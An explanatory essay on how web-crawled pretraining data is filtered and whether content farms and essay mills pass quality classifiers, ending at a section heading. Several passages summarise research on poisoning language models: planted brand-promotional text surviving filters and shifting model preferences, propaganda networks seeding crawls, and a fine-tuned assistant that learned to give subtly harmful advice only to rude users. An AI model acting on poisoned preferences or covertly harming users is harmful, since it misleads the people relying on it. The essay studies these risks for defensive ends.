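Reflection trained its own classifier because it found the older ones from DCLM and FineWeb-Edu unreliable. It tested all three on a random sample of web pages that a language model had marked as worth keeping or not. DCLM's classifier had an AUC of 0.60, FineWeb-Edu's 0.66 and Reflection's 0.95. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen good page above a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The comparison favours Reflection's classifier, which learned from the same language model's judgements. FineWeb-Edu's classifier was also made to find educational pages, and a good page, such as a well-written film review, may not be educational. The low figures still show that "quality" has no agreed meaning, and that a page one classifier rejects may score well with another.

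*CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, describes a small model that gives each page nine scores instead of one, rating qualities such as writing, coherence, knowledge and practical helpfulness from 0 to 3. The researchers also loosened the heuristic filters, which they thought discarded too much good technical text. The loosened filters kept 34.2 billion of 39.1 billion pages, while the usual settings would have kept 12.7 billion. This left more junk to remove using the learned scores, and that step cut the total to 23.2 billion.

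One of the nine scores, safety, could apply directly to essay mills. The grading instructions give a page 0 for safety if it involves serious problems such as "cheating", drugs or gambling. An advert for custom essays might therefore score 0, unless the model treats "cheating" as meaning only fraud. A free essay on the French Revolution would presumably pass, since its text has nothing to do with cheating.

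### How filtering changes a farm's share

Stricter filter settings would have raised the Slovak farm's share, because they removed even more of the other pages. The share after any filter is:

p′ = p·f ÷ (p·f + (1 − p)·g)

Here p is the farm's share of pages before filtering, f is the fraction of the farm's pages the filter keeps, and g is the fraction of other pages it keeps. The table shows three hypothetical cases in which the farm starts with 2% of the pages and the filter keeps 10% of the others.

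| Farm pages kept (f) | Farm's share before | Farm's share after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 9.3% |
| 10% | 2% | 2% |
| 3% | 2% | 0.6% |

The ratio of f to g determines how much a filter changes a farm's prominence. In the first row, the filter drops half of the farm's pages but makes the farm more than four times as prominent.

The formula also covers repetition if f and g are the average number of times each page appears in training. Reflection kept 45% of its filtered English text and used it 1.5 times on average, so g is about 0.68. A farm with 2% of the text before selection, all of it in a top tier used twice, would make up 5.7% of the training text.

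### Which formats the classifiers keep

Wettig and colleagues provide the best available estimates of f and g for different kinds of page. They had Llama 3.1 405B label web pages by format, trained a small model to predict those labels, and applied it to a corpus of 200 billion tokens that had already been heuristically filtered and deduplicated. The small model's labels matched Llama's 92% of the time on pages that Llama labeled with high confidence. The researchers then selected the 30 billion tokens, or 15% of the corpus, that each quality classifier scored highest.

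They published each format's share before and after this selection, so we can calculate how much of the format each classifier kept. Tutorials, for example, rose from 3.6% of the corpus to 6.7% of FineWeb-Edu's selection, so the classifier kept about 15% × 6.7 ÷ 3.6 = 28% of them. The second column of the table is a guess at where pages from essay mills and content farms would fall.

| Format | Pages it might include | Kept by FineWeb-Edu's classifier | Kept by DCLM's classifier |
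|---|---|---|---|
| Spam and adverts | Keyword-stuffed adverts | 3% | 10% |
| Product pages | Essay mills' order pages | 5% | 4% |
| Listicles | "Top 10" articles | 14% | 15% |
| Tutorials | How-to articles | 28% | 21% |
| Question-and-answer forums | Some homework answers | 23% | 48% |
| Nonfiction writing | Some sample essays | 31% | 25% |
| Academic writing | Some sample essays | 54% | 27% |
| All text | | 15% | 15% |

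These are averages for whole formats. Tutorials include Khan Academy courses as well as thin how-to articles, and a classifier may score the two very differently.

### Keyword-stuffed adverts

Both classifiers should give adverts low scores, because a string of search phrases and prices doesn't resemble a lesson or a careful answer. The results in the table are consistent with this, although DCLM's classifier kept about three times as much spam as FineWeb-Edu's. Spam and adverts made up 1.4% of DCLM's selection, down from 2.2%.

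Many adverts never reach a classifier. In CuraWeb, a separate program removes templated text, mainly advertising, before the quality scores are used. FineWeb's heuristic filters also target adverts, because of a failed deduplication experiment. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all crawls at once, starting with the newest. This left only about 10% of the text in one crawl from 2013, and models trained on that text did worse than models trained on the text that had been removed. The remaining text contained more adverts and incoherent lists of keywords.

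Penedo and colleagues do not explain why deduplicating across all crawls left worse text behind, but good pages probably stay online and turn up again in later crawls, while a junk page may appear only once. They switched to deduplicating each crawl separately and used the text left by the earlier method as a sample of low-quality text. They compared it with better text to develop three new rules, one of which drops a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation. Like C4's punctuation rule, it catches price lists but not adverts written in full sentences.

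### Spun articles

FineWeb-Edu's classifier would probably score a spun article about photosynthesis almost as high as the original. It scores a page from an embedding that depends on the page's meaning, which synonyms change only slightly. DCLM's classifier might lower the score more, because spinning produces word pairs that rarely occur in good answers, but most of the pairs in a lightly spun article are still normal.

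A page at streetkids.ca is a possible example. Its address contains the search phrase "depression symptoms adolescents", and its first sentence begins "The term depression symptoms adolescents refers to the presence of one pole". This makes no sense as written, but it would work as a definition if the term were "unipolar depression". A person or program probably took an existing article and replaced the medical term with the search phrase. The next few sentences are ordinary, readable descriptions of symptoms. The page's FineWeb-Edu score is 3.5, comfortably above the pass mark. This kind of text can therefore pass, but one page is not enough to estimate how often it does.

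Badly spun articles may score worse. Li and colleagues report that their model rejected pages mostly for problems of form, such as garbled text and broken sentences. The garbled Ultius text, for example, could be rejected as incoherent.

Researchers made a collection of original and spun paragraphs to test plagiarism software. Scoring both versions of each paragraph with a quality classifier would directly measure how much spinning lowers the score. No one appears to have published such a result.

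### How-to articles from content farms

An eHow-style article explains one practical task in plain sentences, which is close to the kind of text both classifiers score highly. Both kept tutorials at well above the average rate of 15% and listicles at close to that rate.

The quality of the advice makes little difference to the score. eHow's useless chicken recipe presumably had the same words and layout as a useful one. Li and colleagues' filter is slightly more likely to tell them apart, because a later stage adds up scores for knowledge, educational value, practical helpfulness and reasoning, and vague advice should get zero for helpfulness. But a page passes with any total above 1 out of 12, so a thin article could still pass and would then appear less often in the final sample.

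Selecting data to improve benchmark scores also favors how-to text. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 tiny models on different mixes of formats to predict the best mix for each test. For HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, the best predicted mix had 20.2% tutorials, more than five times their normal share. For MMLU, which tests school and university subjects, the best predicted mix had only 5.3% tutorials, practically no spam, and 16.8% academic writing, compared with a normal share of 2.7%.

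### Do sample essays pass because they look educational?

A sample essay should score well with both classifiers. It explains a school or university subject in continuous prose, which fits Llama 3's grading instructions, and its vocabulary is closer to that of an explanation than that of a sales pitch. FineWeb-Edu has a larger share of text on education, history and culture than FineWeb does, and these are common essay subjects.

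Wettig and colleagues have no format for student essays. Their academic writing category includes theses and literature reviews, and their nonfiction writing category includes essays by professional writers. A page with a short essay and a lot of sales text might instead count as a product page. FineWeb-Edu's classifier kept 54% of academic writing, 31% of nonfiction writing and 5% of product pages, so the amount of advertising on an essay page could determine whether the classifier keeps it.

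In another experiment, they copied each classifier's mix of topics and formats but chose the pages within each category at random. Models trained on these pages got 84% of the gain in average benchmark score that FineWeb-Edu's classifier produced, but only 35% of the gain from DCLM's. This suggests that FineWeb-Edu's advantage comes mostly from choosing the right topics and formats, and much less from choosing the best pages within them. A mediocre essay could therefore score well if it is on a favoured topic.

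FineWeb-Edu also contains pages similar to what homework sites and essay mills publish. An eNotes answer about Abraham Maslow's remark on hammers and nails scored 3.6, a write-up of a science fair project on age and flexibility scored 3.7, and a SparkNotes study question about Aeneas leaving Dido, with a model answer, scored 3.8. These may all be good pages, and none is from a known essay mill, but they fit the pattern in the MMLU-based selection described earlier, where eNotes also ranked high.

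All this makes the hypothesis plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it on essay mills. A test would need the following steps.

1. Collect sample essays from known essay mills, essays on the same subjects from schools and universities, and random web pages, all from FineWeb before educational filtering.
2. Score every page with both classifiers and compare the pass rates. With 400 pages in each group, random error would be about 5 percentage points either way.
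3. Remove the sales text from the essay-mill pages and score them again.

If the hypothesis is right, the essay-mill essays should pass about as often as the school essays and much more often than random pages. If the scores rise in the third step, the advertising was lowering them.

The filter could noticeably increase essay mills' share of a corpus, though that share would still be small. The 1,000 hypothetical essay mills in the discussion of C4 made up 0.12% of the corpus's tokens. If the filter kept 54% of their text and 15% of everything else, their share would rise to 0.43%.

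### Nonsense and fluent errors

Some website owners set traps for AI crawlers, using software that generates endless meaningless pages. These traps are not content farms, but they are a useful test of filters because nobody would want their text in a corpus. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found pages from several such sites in Common Crawl and ran them through their own reconstructions of well-known filtering pipelines.

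FineWeb's pipeline kept 3.0% of the archived pages from one site and 69.1% of those from another, though neither site's text made sense. The second figure comes from only 55 distinct pages, compared with 495 for the first, but the difference is far too large to be chance. Zhang and colleagues traced the gap to the pages' layout.

For comparison, the pipeline kept 8.7% of a random sample of raw crawl pages. Only 28.1% of that sample was in English, and FineWeb drops pages in other languages, so it kept about 31% of the English ones. Putting these figures into the formula gives the effect of filtering on a site that started with 2% of the English pages.

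| Nonsense site | Pages kept | Share before (hypothetical) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.0% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Second | 69.1% | 2% | 4.4% |

The same pipeline would nearly eliminate one nonsense site and more than double the share of the other, so its success rate on one site is little help in predicting how it will do on another.

The pipeline's estimate for the first site matches the released FineWeb. Common Crawl had captured 36 of the site's pages in two of its crawls, and when Zhang and colleagues searched FineWeb's data from those crawls, they found one of the pages. It included the phrase "the Red Sox against the Dutch".

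FineWeb's pipeline uses only heuristic filters, so its results do not test a learned classifier. DCLM's pipeline includes one and kept 5.9% of the first site's pages. On the second site, DCLM's classifier rejected some pages that had passed every heuristic filter, so it provides some extra protection against nonsense.

Fluent text with false content is harder to catch. Zhang and colleagues also examined a service that deliberately gives crawlers readable but faulty text, and found at least one defect, such as an invented fact or broken logic, in 69.6% of the 158 text documents they checked. DCLM's classifier put 42.6% of the service's text above its pass mark, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl. FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave the text an average score of 1.21, slightly above the 1.14 for ordinary FineWeb pages, though both are well below the pass mark of 3. Most of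 the text imitates technical documentation, which might explain the good scores. A content farm's errors are usually careless rather than deliberate, but these classifiers cannot detect either kind.

### Blocking whole domains

A blocklist removes every page from the domains on it, so it could remove a fluent sample essay that a classifier would keep. The FineWeb team uses a public list of adult sites. Li and colleagues combined public lists with their own rules to remove adult and spam sites, which cut their collection by 5.5%, from 41.4 billion pages to 39.1 billion. Neither paper mentions essay mills, and a list of spam domains might not include them.

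The main difficulty with blocklists is the number of small sites. In Wettig and colleagues' corpus, about 18,500 domains had more than 1,000 pages each and 14.7 million had fewer. Nobody can review millions of domains by hand, and a blocked essay mill can move to a new address. Blocking a shared domain, such as either of the two that hosted the Slovak farm, also removes legitimate pages. A blocklist would also miss an essay-mill advert on a university's website unless it blocked the whole site.

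Corpus makers must also decide which sites to block. Few would object to losing an essay mill's order pages. But Chegg and eNotes have a lot of text that resembles exam questions and answers, and removing it might lower a model's scores on the tests that developers use to compare corpora.

### Higher scores, narrower coverage

Higher benchmark scores are the main argument for quality classifiers. Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from either FineWeb or its educational subset, FineWeb-Edu. Training on FineWeb-Edu raised accuracy on MMLU from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. In Wettig and colleagues' experiments, the average over nine benchmarks was 51.6% without a classifier, 54.2% with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and 55.1% with the DCLM classifier.

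A classifier can therefore be worth using even if it lets many farm pages through. These results measure the effect of the whole selection, so they don't show whether the remaining farm pages do harm. The gain could come from removing spam or adding science articles.

The cost is a loss of variety. Li and colleagues sorted 50 million pages from each of several corpora into 26 subjects and calculated the entropy of the result:

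H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of subject i, and a higher H means a more even spread. Common Crawl had 4.44 bits, the same as a collection split equally among about 22 subjects. DCLM had 4.31 bits (about 20 subjects), and FineWeb-Edu had 3.73 (about 13). Science and health together made up more than a third of FineWeb-Edu.

This narrowing affects what models can do. In Wettig and colleagues' tests, FineWeb-Edu's selection lowered the HellaSwag score from 57.5% to 56.0% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary web text. Li and colleagues compared 3-billion-parameter models trained on 200 billion tokens. CuraWeb, their own more varied corpus, gave the highest average over ten benchmarks, at 48.1%, compared with 46.3% for DCLM and 44.3% for FineWeb-Edu.

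As another remedy, Wettig and colleagues fixed the proportions of topics and formats in advance and used the classifier only to choose the best pages within each category. This raised FineWeb-Edu's average score from 54.2% to 56.2%. But the mix that suited both MMLU and HellaSwag was 20.3% tutorials, and tutorials made up only 3.6% of the corpus. Reaching that share takes roughly 85% of the available tutorial text, so the classifier can reject only about 15% of it, however thin the articles are.

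## Do these pages make models less accurate or less honest?

A model could become less accurate if it learned false claims from content farm pages that pass the filters, especially claims that many pages repeat. Pages without false claims could also reduce its accuracy if they made it learn less from the rest of the corpus. Separately, the model might become less honest if it learned to imitate authors who write to deceive.

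No one appears to have trained a model on pages from essay mills or content farms and compared it with a model trained without them. The available experiments use propaganda, invented biographies, social media posts and short stories instead. Several measure accuracy or something close to it, but none measures honesty, meaning whether a model states what it otherwise represents as true.

### A political content farm in Common Crawl

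The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that have used AI tools to publish millions of pieces of propaganda. It works much like a content farm, but to spread political claims rather than to earn advertising money. *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, found 37 pages from the network's English-language site in Common Crawl in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

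The growth is striking, but 40,000 pages is still a small number. The farm in the Slovak part of FineWeb2 had about 35 times as many, and even if a single monthly crawl contained all 40,000, they would make up only 0.002% of it.

DFRLab also looked for signs that a model had learned from such pages. It gave the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of an article and checked whether the model continued with the rest. The model's knowledge cutoff is December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its articles, so the test could not cover Pravda. The table shows the results for other material.

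| Material | In Common Crawl | Reproduced by the model |
|---|---|---|
| An article by the Russian broadcaster RT with a false claim about biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| A press release by the Chinese broadcaster CGTN about a documentary | Readable text | Almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, part of the Russian campaign Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
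| Articles from Glassbridge, a pro-China network | Empty pages, because the crawler does not run the scripts that load the text | No |

The model also completed phone numbers and addresses from paid company announcements, which are the nearest thing in the audit to commercial farm text.

Near-verbatim recall is good evidence that a text was in the training data, though possibly as a copy on another site. It provides little evidence about accuracy. A model that continues the RT article correctly is predicting what that article contains, and might still answer a plain question about the laboratories correctly. The audit measured memorisation, so its warning that Pravda's pages will skew future models is a forecast. The test also found no trace of thousands of archived Doppelgänger pages, which is another reason for caution.

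### Chatbots and questions that few pages answer

Tests of whether chatbots repeat Kremlin claims have produced very different results. The company NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* asked four chatbots 13 questions that April, repeating each question from two countries, and found that 21 of 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models and found that fewer than 10% agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions came from propaganda.

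At the other extreme, *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by GDI, which tracks disinformation, found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their 128 counted answers. GDI deliberately chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage.

The choice of questions probably explains much of the disagreement. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 34 answers cited a Pravda site, and almost all of them answered narrow questions about details other outlets had not covered. On questions about widely debunked claims, the chatbots had better pages to draw on.

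These studies measure a kind of accuracy, but they cannot show what the models learned in training. The chatbots could search the web while answering, so a false answer may have come from a page they had just found.

The same pattern could still apply to training on content farms. If a farm gets the date of the French Revolution wrong, thousands of other pages have it right, but if it invents a drying time for an obscure brand of glue, its page may be the only one on the subject. Farms have good commercial reasons to cover such narrow topics. The persistence of "vegetative electron microscopy" suggests that models can learn an error from very few pages.

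### How much planted text survives, and what it changes

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often promotional or false text on someone else's web page would reach a training corpus. They simulated the process on real Common Crawl pages with the filters from Dolma 3. Text extraction preserved the planted text in 71.9% of cases. After that, 5.5% of the pages passed all the filters:

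0.288 (heuristic filters) × 0.404 (English only) × 0.471 (quality classifier) = 0.055

The middle step mostly removes pages in other languages. For pages already in English, the rate would be closer to 0.288 × 0.471, or 14%, provided the heuristic filters remove the same share of pages in every language. Similar pages without planted text passed at a rate of 7.2%, which was not significantly different from the rate for pages with it. The planted text apparently had no effect on the filtering, so an advert for an essay service on a university's website would probably get through about as often as the page around it.

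The probability that outside text would reach the corpus was 0.13% across all pages in a crawl, including the large majority that give no way to add such text.

Graf and colleagues then trained models on ordinary web text mixed with a very small amount of text praising one brand over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault. The added text resembles paid recommendations on an affiliate site. For new questions about the same brands, they compared the probability of an answer favouring the promoted brand with the probability of the same answer with the names swapped. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the smallest and largest models preferred the promoted brand.

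| Share of tokens praising the brand | 65 million parameters, base model | Same model after fine-tuning | 1.3 billion parameters, base model | Same model after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 | 56.5 | 52.5 | 51.3 |
| 0.001% | 58.3 | 58.2 | 63.7 | 53.6 |
| 0.01% | 64.8 | 62.0 | 71.2 | 54.6 |
| 0.1% | 73.9 | 63.9 | 71.5 | 54.0 |

The larger base model shifted by 11 points when only one token in 100,000 came from the promotional text. Supervised fine-tuning on ordinary assistant conversations then removed most of the effect, and more of it in the larger models. This result is reassuring for finished assistants, although commercial models are far larger than those tested and go through much more post-training.

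The highest dose is close to the share of C4 that the 1,000 hypothetical essay mills would make up. But all the promotional text in the experiment encouraged the same preference, whereas essay mills' pages cover every school subject. Those pages would have a comparable effect only through a message they share, perhaps that buying an essay is safe. The researchers also wrote the experiment's text themselves, and they measured a learned preference rather than accuracy or honesty, since there is no correct answer to whether Citroen is better than Renault.

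### Junk that slows the learning of facts

A page can also do harm without containing anything false. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied this with biographies of invented people, each with six facts such as a birth date and an employer. Because the facts were random, the researchers could calculate how much information a model had stored and compare it with the model's size:

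capacity ratio = bits of factual information stored ÷ number of parameters

Models similar to GPT-2 stored about 2 bits per parameter (an internal number that training adjusts) when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

The researchers then mixed the useful biographies with junk, which made up seven eighths of the training tokens. In the main version, the junk was biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other people. Each person appeared less than once on average, so the model had no real chance to learn about them. In another version, the junk repeated the biographies of only 1,000 people.

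| Junk (seven eighths of the text) | Times each useful fact appeared | Useful facts stored, compared with no junk and 100 appearances |
|---|---|---|
| Varied | 100 | As little as one twentieth |
| Varied | 300 | One third |
| Varied | 600 | Two thirds |
| Varied | 1,000 | About three quarters |
| Repetitive | 100 | The same |
| Varied, with a marker on useful documents | 100 | Half |
| Varied, with a marker on useful documents | 300 | The same |

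In the first row, for example, a model with 100 million parameters would normally store about 100 million bits if each fact appeared 100 times in training, enough for the facts about roughly 2 million people. With varied junk added, it might store the facts about only 100,000.

The junk did this by slowing down the learning of everything else. It did not fill up the model's memory, because the model memorized almost none of it. That is why showing the model the useful facts more often recovered much of what was lost. The harm should therefore be greatest for rare facts.

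Given the result for repetitive junk, a thousand spun copies of one article may do much less harm of this kind than a thousand pages of unrelated serial numbers and prices. The Slovak farm probably falls in between, because it recombined existing fragments in new ways.

A twentyfold loss is very unlikely in practice. The Slovak farm made up about an eighth of the words in its corpus, while junk made up seven eighths in this experiment. The junk biographies also used the same sentence patterns as the useful ones, so the model could not tell them apart by their wording. Farm pages often have a recognisable style, which might help a model treat them differently. The experiment measured how many facts a model can recall, which is one part of accuracy. It did not test honesty and used no real web pages.

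### Labelling each page with its source

The last two rows of the table show the effect of putting a special marker at the start of each useful document. The model was given no explanation of the marker, but it evidently learned that the facts after it were worth storing. Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that a site's domain name could serve the same purpose in a real corpus.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the site's domain in front of every page of web text from DCLM for the first 90% of training. They left it out for the last 10% so that the finished model would also work without it. With 1.6 billion parameters and 160 billion tokens, the model averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks, against 55.7% for normal training. Normal training needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. A test with the domains scrambled into codes showed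 that they help mainly by marking which pages belong together.

The labelled model also learned to answer differently depending on the site named. On a test of common knowledge, it scored 54.7% with no address in front of each question, 53.6% with the address of the forum 4chan, and 60.9% with the address of the trivia site Fact Monster. A model trained this way might also learn that an essay mill's pages are less reliable than a university's, without anyone having to compile a list of essay mills, but the researchers did not test that.

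One of the ten benchmarks was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. It measures accuracy rather than honesty, because the model gets credit for a true answer whatever it represents internally. Labels raised the score from 35.2% to 38.5%. This is weak evidence that labels protect a model from false claims in particular, because normal training on 240 billion tokens reached 37.8% and each figure comes from a single training run.

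Later results suggest that the label must be precise. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with full web addresses on 60 billion tokens matched one trained normally on 100 billion, but coarse quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found a similar reduction in training tokens with more finely graded quality scores. A simple good-or-bad label for content farm pages might therefore be too crude to help.

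Labels can also make models worse. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages, in which the researchers controlled every pattern in the text. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring the kind of document from a short passage, which is all a user's brief question provides, and did worse on tasks that depended on that inference.

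### "Brain rot" from social media posts

In the best-known experiment on junk text, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, continued the pretraining of four small assistants on posts from Twitter/X. They defined junk in two ways:

- **By engagement.** Junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts and replies. Control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement at all.
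- **By content.** GPT-4o-mini sorted posts into junk, such as clickbait and conspiracy theories, and good-quality writing. It agreed with human judges 76% of the time.

The control groups are important because training on any tweets changes an assistant. Each group received the same amount of text, about 1.2 million tokens for the engagement version, followed by the same short round of instruction training. The researchers measured the difference with Hedges' g:

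g = c × (average score after junk − average score after control) ÷ standard deviation

Here c corrects for the small sample of four models. Both kinds of junk lowered reasoning and long-text comprehension by more than 0.3 standard deviations, which is usually considered a small to medium effect.

The researchers also trained one model, Llama 3 8B, on different proportions of junk. The table shows its accuracy on difficult school science questions when it had to reason step by step. Before training on tweets, it scored 77.2%.

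| Share of junk posts | Junk by engagement | Junk by content |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| 20% | 71.2% | 77.6% |
| 50% | 69.3% | 77.3% |
| 80% | 64.1% | 77.6% |
| 100% | 57.2% | 67.7% |

The headline result is the fall from 72.1% to 57.2%, but 20% junk made hardly any difference, and known farms make up a smaller share than that even in small languages. Junk defined by its content, which is closer to what makes a farm page bad, did no measurable harm until it replaced all the good posts.

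Most of the errors also seem specific to short posts. After training on engagement junk, the model skipped its reasoning altogether in 84% of its failures, and Xing and colleagues think that brief, fragmented posts encourage this. A content farm article is usually hundreds of words long. Popularity also had an effect, since selecting posts by popularity alone lowered the score by 16.6 points, compared with 10 points for length alone. But popularity on a social network has no obvious equivalent on a content farm, where most readers arrive from a search engine and leave.

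The training procedure also differs. A normal corpus mixes junk with other text from the beginning, while these models were trained on nothing but tweets after their original training had finished. The damage was hard to undo. After ten times as much instruction training, Llama 3 was still 17.3 points below its original score. Xing and colleagues limit their findings to Twitter/X posts and the models they tested.

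The science questions measure accuracy. The study also reported more compliance with harmful requests and higher scores for "dark" personality traits, but neither measures honesty. The personality results were also unstable. Llama 3's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after training on engagement junk, but it rose to 39.7 even after training on the control posts.

### Traits from characters in stories

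Content farms and essay mills deceive people by inventing authors, hiding referral fees and writing essays for students to pass off as their own. If a model picked up such habits from its training text, it could become less honest even if every fact it learned was correct.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) provides the best evidence that something like this can happen. It fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people asking each other for advice. In 100 of the stories, someone insulted a helpful character, who then began giving subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. In the rest, everyone stayed polite and the advice was good. The stories contained no AI systems.

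The researchers then tested the assistant in ordinary conversations on subjects absent from the stories, such as a kitchen circuit breaker that keeps tripping. It gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite users. When trained without the 100 stories, it gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users. The assistant had therefore learned to give harmful advice, and to give it only to rude users, from fewer than 2% of the examples.

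Some characters influenced the assistant more than others. In one test, helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. The researchers also swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn. The assistant adopted the helpful characters' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' habit about 10% of the time. In another test, it copied characters who had mugs or sweatshirts from elite universities more often than otherwise similar characters whose mugs or sweatshirts came from other universities (49.6% against 21.7%).

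This suggests that essay mills' adverts are a greater risk than their essays. Nothing in the text of a sample essay about *Hamlet* shows that a student will hand it in under a false name, so a model trained to predict its words learns how to write about *Hamlet* without learning about the deception. An advert, however, may describe a polite, well-qualified expert who writes whatever the customer needs and keeps it secret, which is close to the kind of character whose traits transferred most easily.

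Quality filters reduce this risk because they remove most of the adverts, which openly describe the deception, and keep far more of the academic writing.

This application to essay mills is speculative. The assistant in *Story Imprinting* learned from thousands of very similar artificial stories after it had finished its normal training. A few adverts among billions of web pages are a much weaker influence. Simple habits survived when the researchers diluted the stories with UltraChat, the collection that contains the garbled Ultius text, but a base model picked up the traits much less strongly from a mixture resembling pretraining data.

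The study also measured harmful advice, which is not quite the same as dishonesty. To show dishonesty, the researchers would have needed evidence that the assistant internally represented its own advice as bad. A direct test for essay mills could train one copy of a model on essay-mill pages and another on university writing guides. Both would answer the same factual questions twice, once plainly and once in the role of a salesperson with a reason to lie. If the essay-mill copy contradicted its plain answers more often than the other copy did, the pages would have made it less honest.

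### The case for keeping some bad data

Removing every bad page might not produce the best model. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion parameters on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. The posts made up as much as 25% of the text. Adding them made the base models more toxic. But after the researchers applied methods for reducing toxicity, the models trained on some 4chan posts were less toxic than the model trained on C4 alone.

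The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan posts. The scores run from 0 to 100, and higher means more toxic.

| Method applied after pretraining | Clean data | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferences between answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
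| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means shifting the model's internal activity away from a direction that represents toxicity. It works best if that direction has little to do with anything else. The researchers measured how far a concept overlaps with others as follows:

entanglement of concept i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

Each v is a direction of length 1 inside the model. A value of 0 means the concept has a direction to itself, and 1 means it shares one completely. In a toy model, a concept with few training examples overlapped heavily with others, and adding examples reduced the overlap. In a model trained on few examples of abuse, the concept of abuse may therefore overlap with harmless ideas, so that suppressing it damages them too.

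Steering worked best when 4chan posts made up about 10% of the training data, and strong steering made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. The study measured toxicity, not accuracy or honesty, and 4chan posts are very different from content farm pages.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) similarly found that adding documents about AI systems that behave well improved models more than removing discussion of AI systems that behave badly. Many of the added documents described a system that considered a bad action and then chose a good one. The paper allows that developers may still need to remove especially harmful examples.

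The argument for keeping some content-farm pages in training data is strongest for obvious spam. A model needs some examples of misleading adverts to recognise them, and developers could then train it not to write that way. Current filters already leave some examples in the corpus.

The argument is much weaker for careless how-to articles. Abuse is usually visible in the wording, so a model can learn to represent it as a separate concept. A recipe with the wrong cooking time looks just like a correct one, so a model can learn about the error only from other pages that give the right time.

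## Do these pages explain the style of AI writing?

Chatbot prose is often upbeat and uses many contrasts such as "it's not just X, it's Y", like marketing copy. It also often reads like a five-paragraph school essay, which introduces its subject, makes its points in tidy paragraphs and ends by repeating them. Content farms and essay mills publish a lot of both kinds of writing, and quality classifiers tend to keep expository prose, so it is reasonable to suspect that chatbots learned their style from these pages.

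The suspicion depends on the assumptions that such pages are common in training data and that a model writes in the style most common in that data. If both were true, a base model should write like a chatbot before any post-training.

### The case for a source on the web

After a client complained that one of his proposals sounded like ChatGPT, the writer Marcus Olang' traced the resemblance to the compositions he was taught to write for Kenya's primary school leaving exam (*I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT*, 2025). Pupils learned to open with a proverb, to replace "walked" with something like "strode purposefully", and to return to the proverb at the end. Olang' thinks ChatGPT writes this way because it learned from formal English in books, academic papers and legal documents, and he does not mention essay mills.

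Kenya's essay-writing trade could connect these pages to the style of AI writing. Context's *Why pay ghost writers in Kenya when AI can do your essays?* reported in 2023 on Kenyan graduates who write coursework for students in Europe and the United States. One graduate charged $200 to $300 a month per student and had helped about 30 students since 2018. A Facebook group for writers and students had more than 170,000 members, but there are no reliable statistics on the size of the trade.

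Commissioned essays stay off the web, so a crawler could pick up the writers' style only from free samples. Some readers could also tell essay-mill writing from AI writing. An American student told Context that his professor had returned an essay by ChatGPT but did not flag most of his Kenyan writers' work.

Other explanations involve different parts of the web. Bestvater and colleagues suggest that models overuse some words and punctuation because certain kinds of writing are overrepresented in their training data, and note that journalists and academics use many em dashes. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) attributes em dashes to markdown, a simple notation for headings and lists that is common on programming sites, and argues that post-training then amplifies the habit. The markdown explanation is more plausible for code repositories than for ordinary websites, where a crawler usually fetches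 the finished page rather than its markdown source. The paper also says that em dash rates vary widely between AI companies' models. Pretraining alone would not easily explain that, since the companies draw on much of the same public web.

### Rare words that became common

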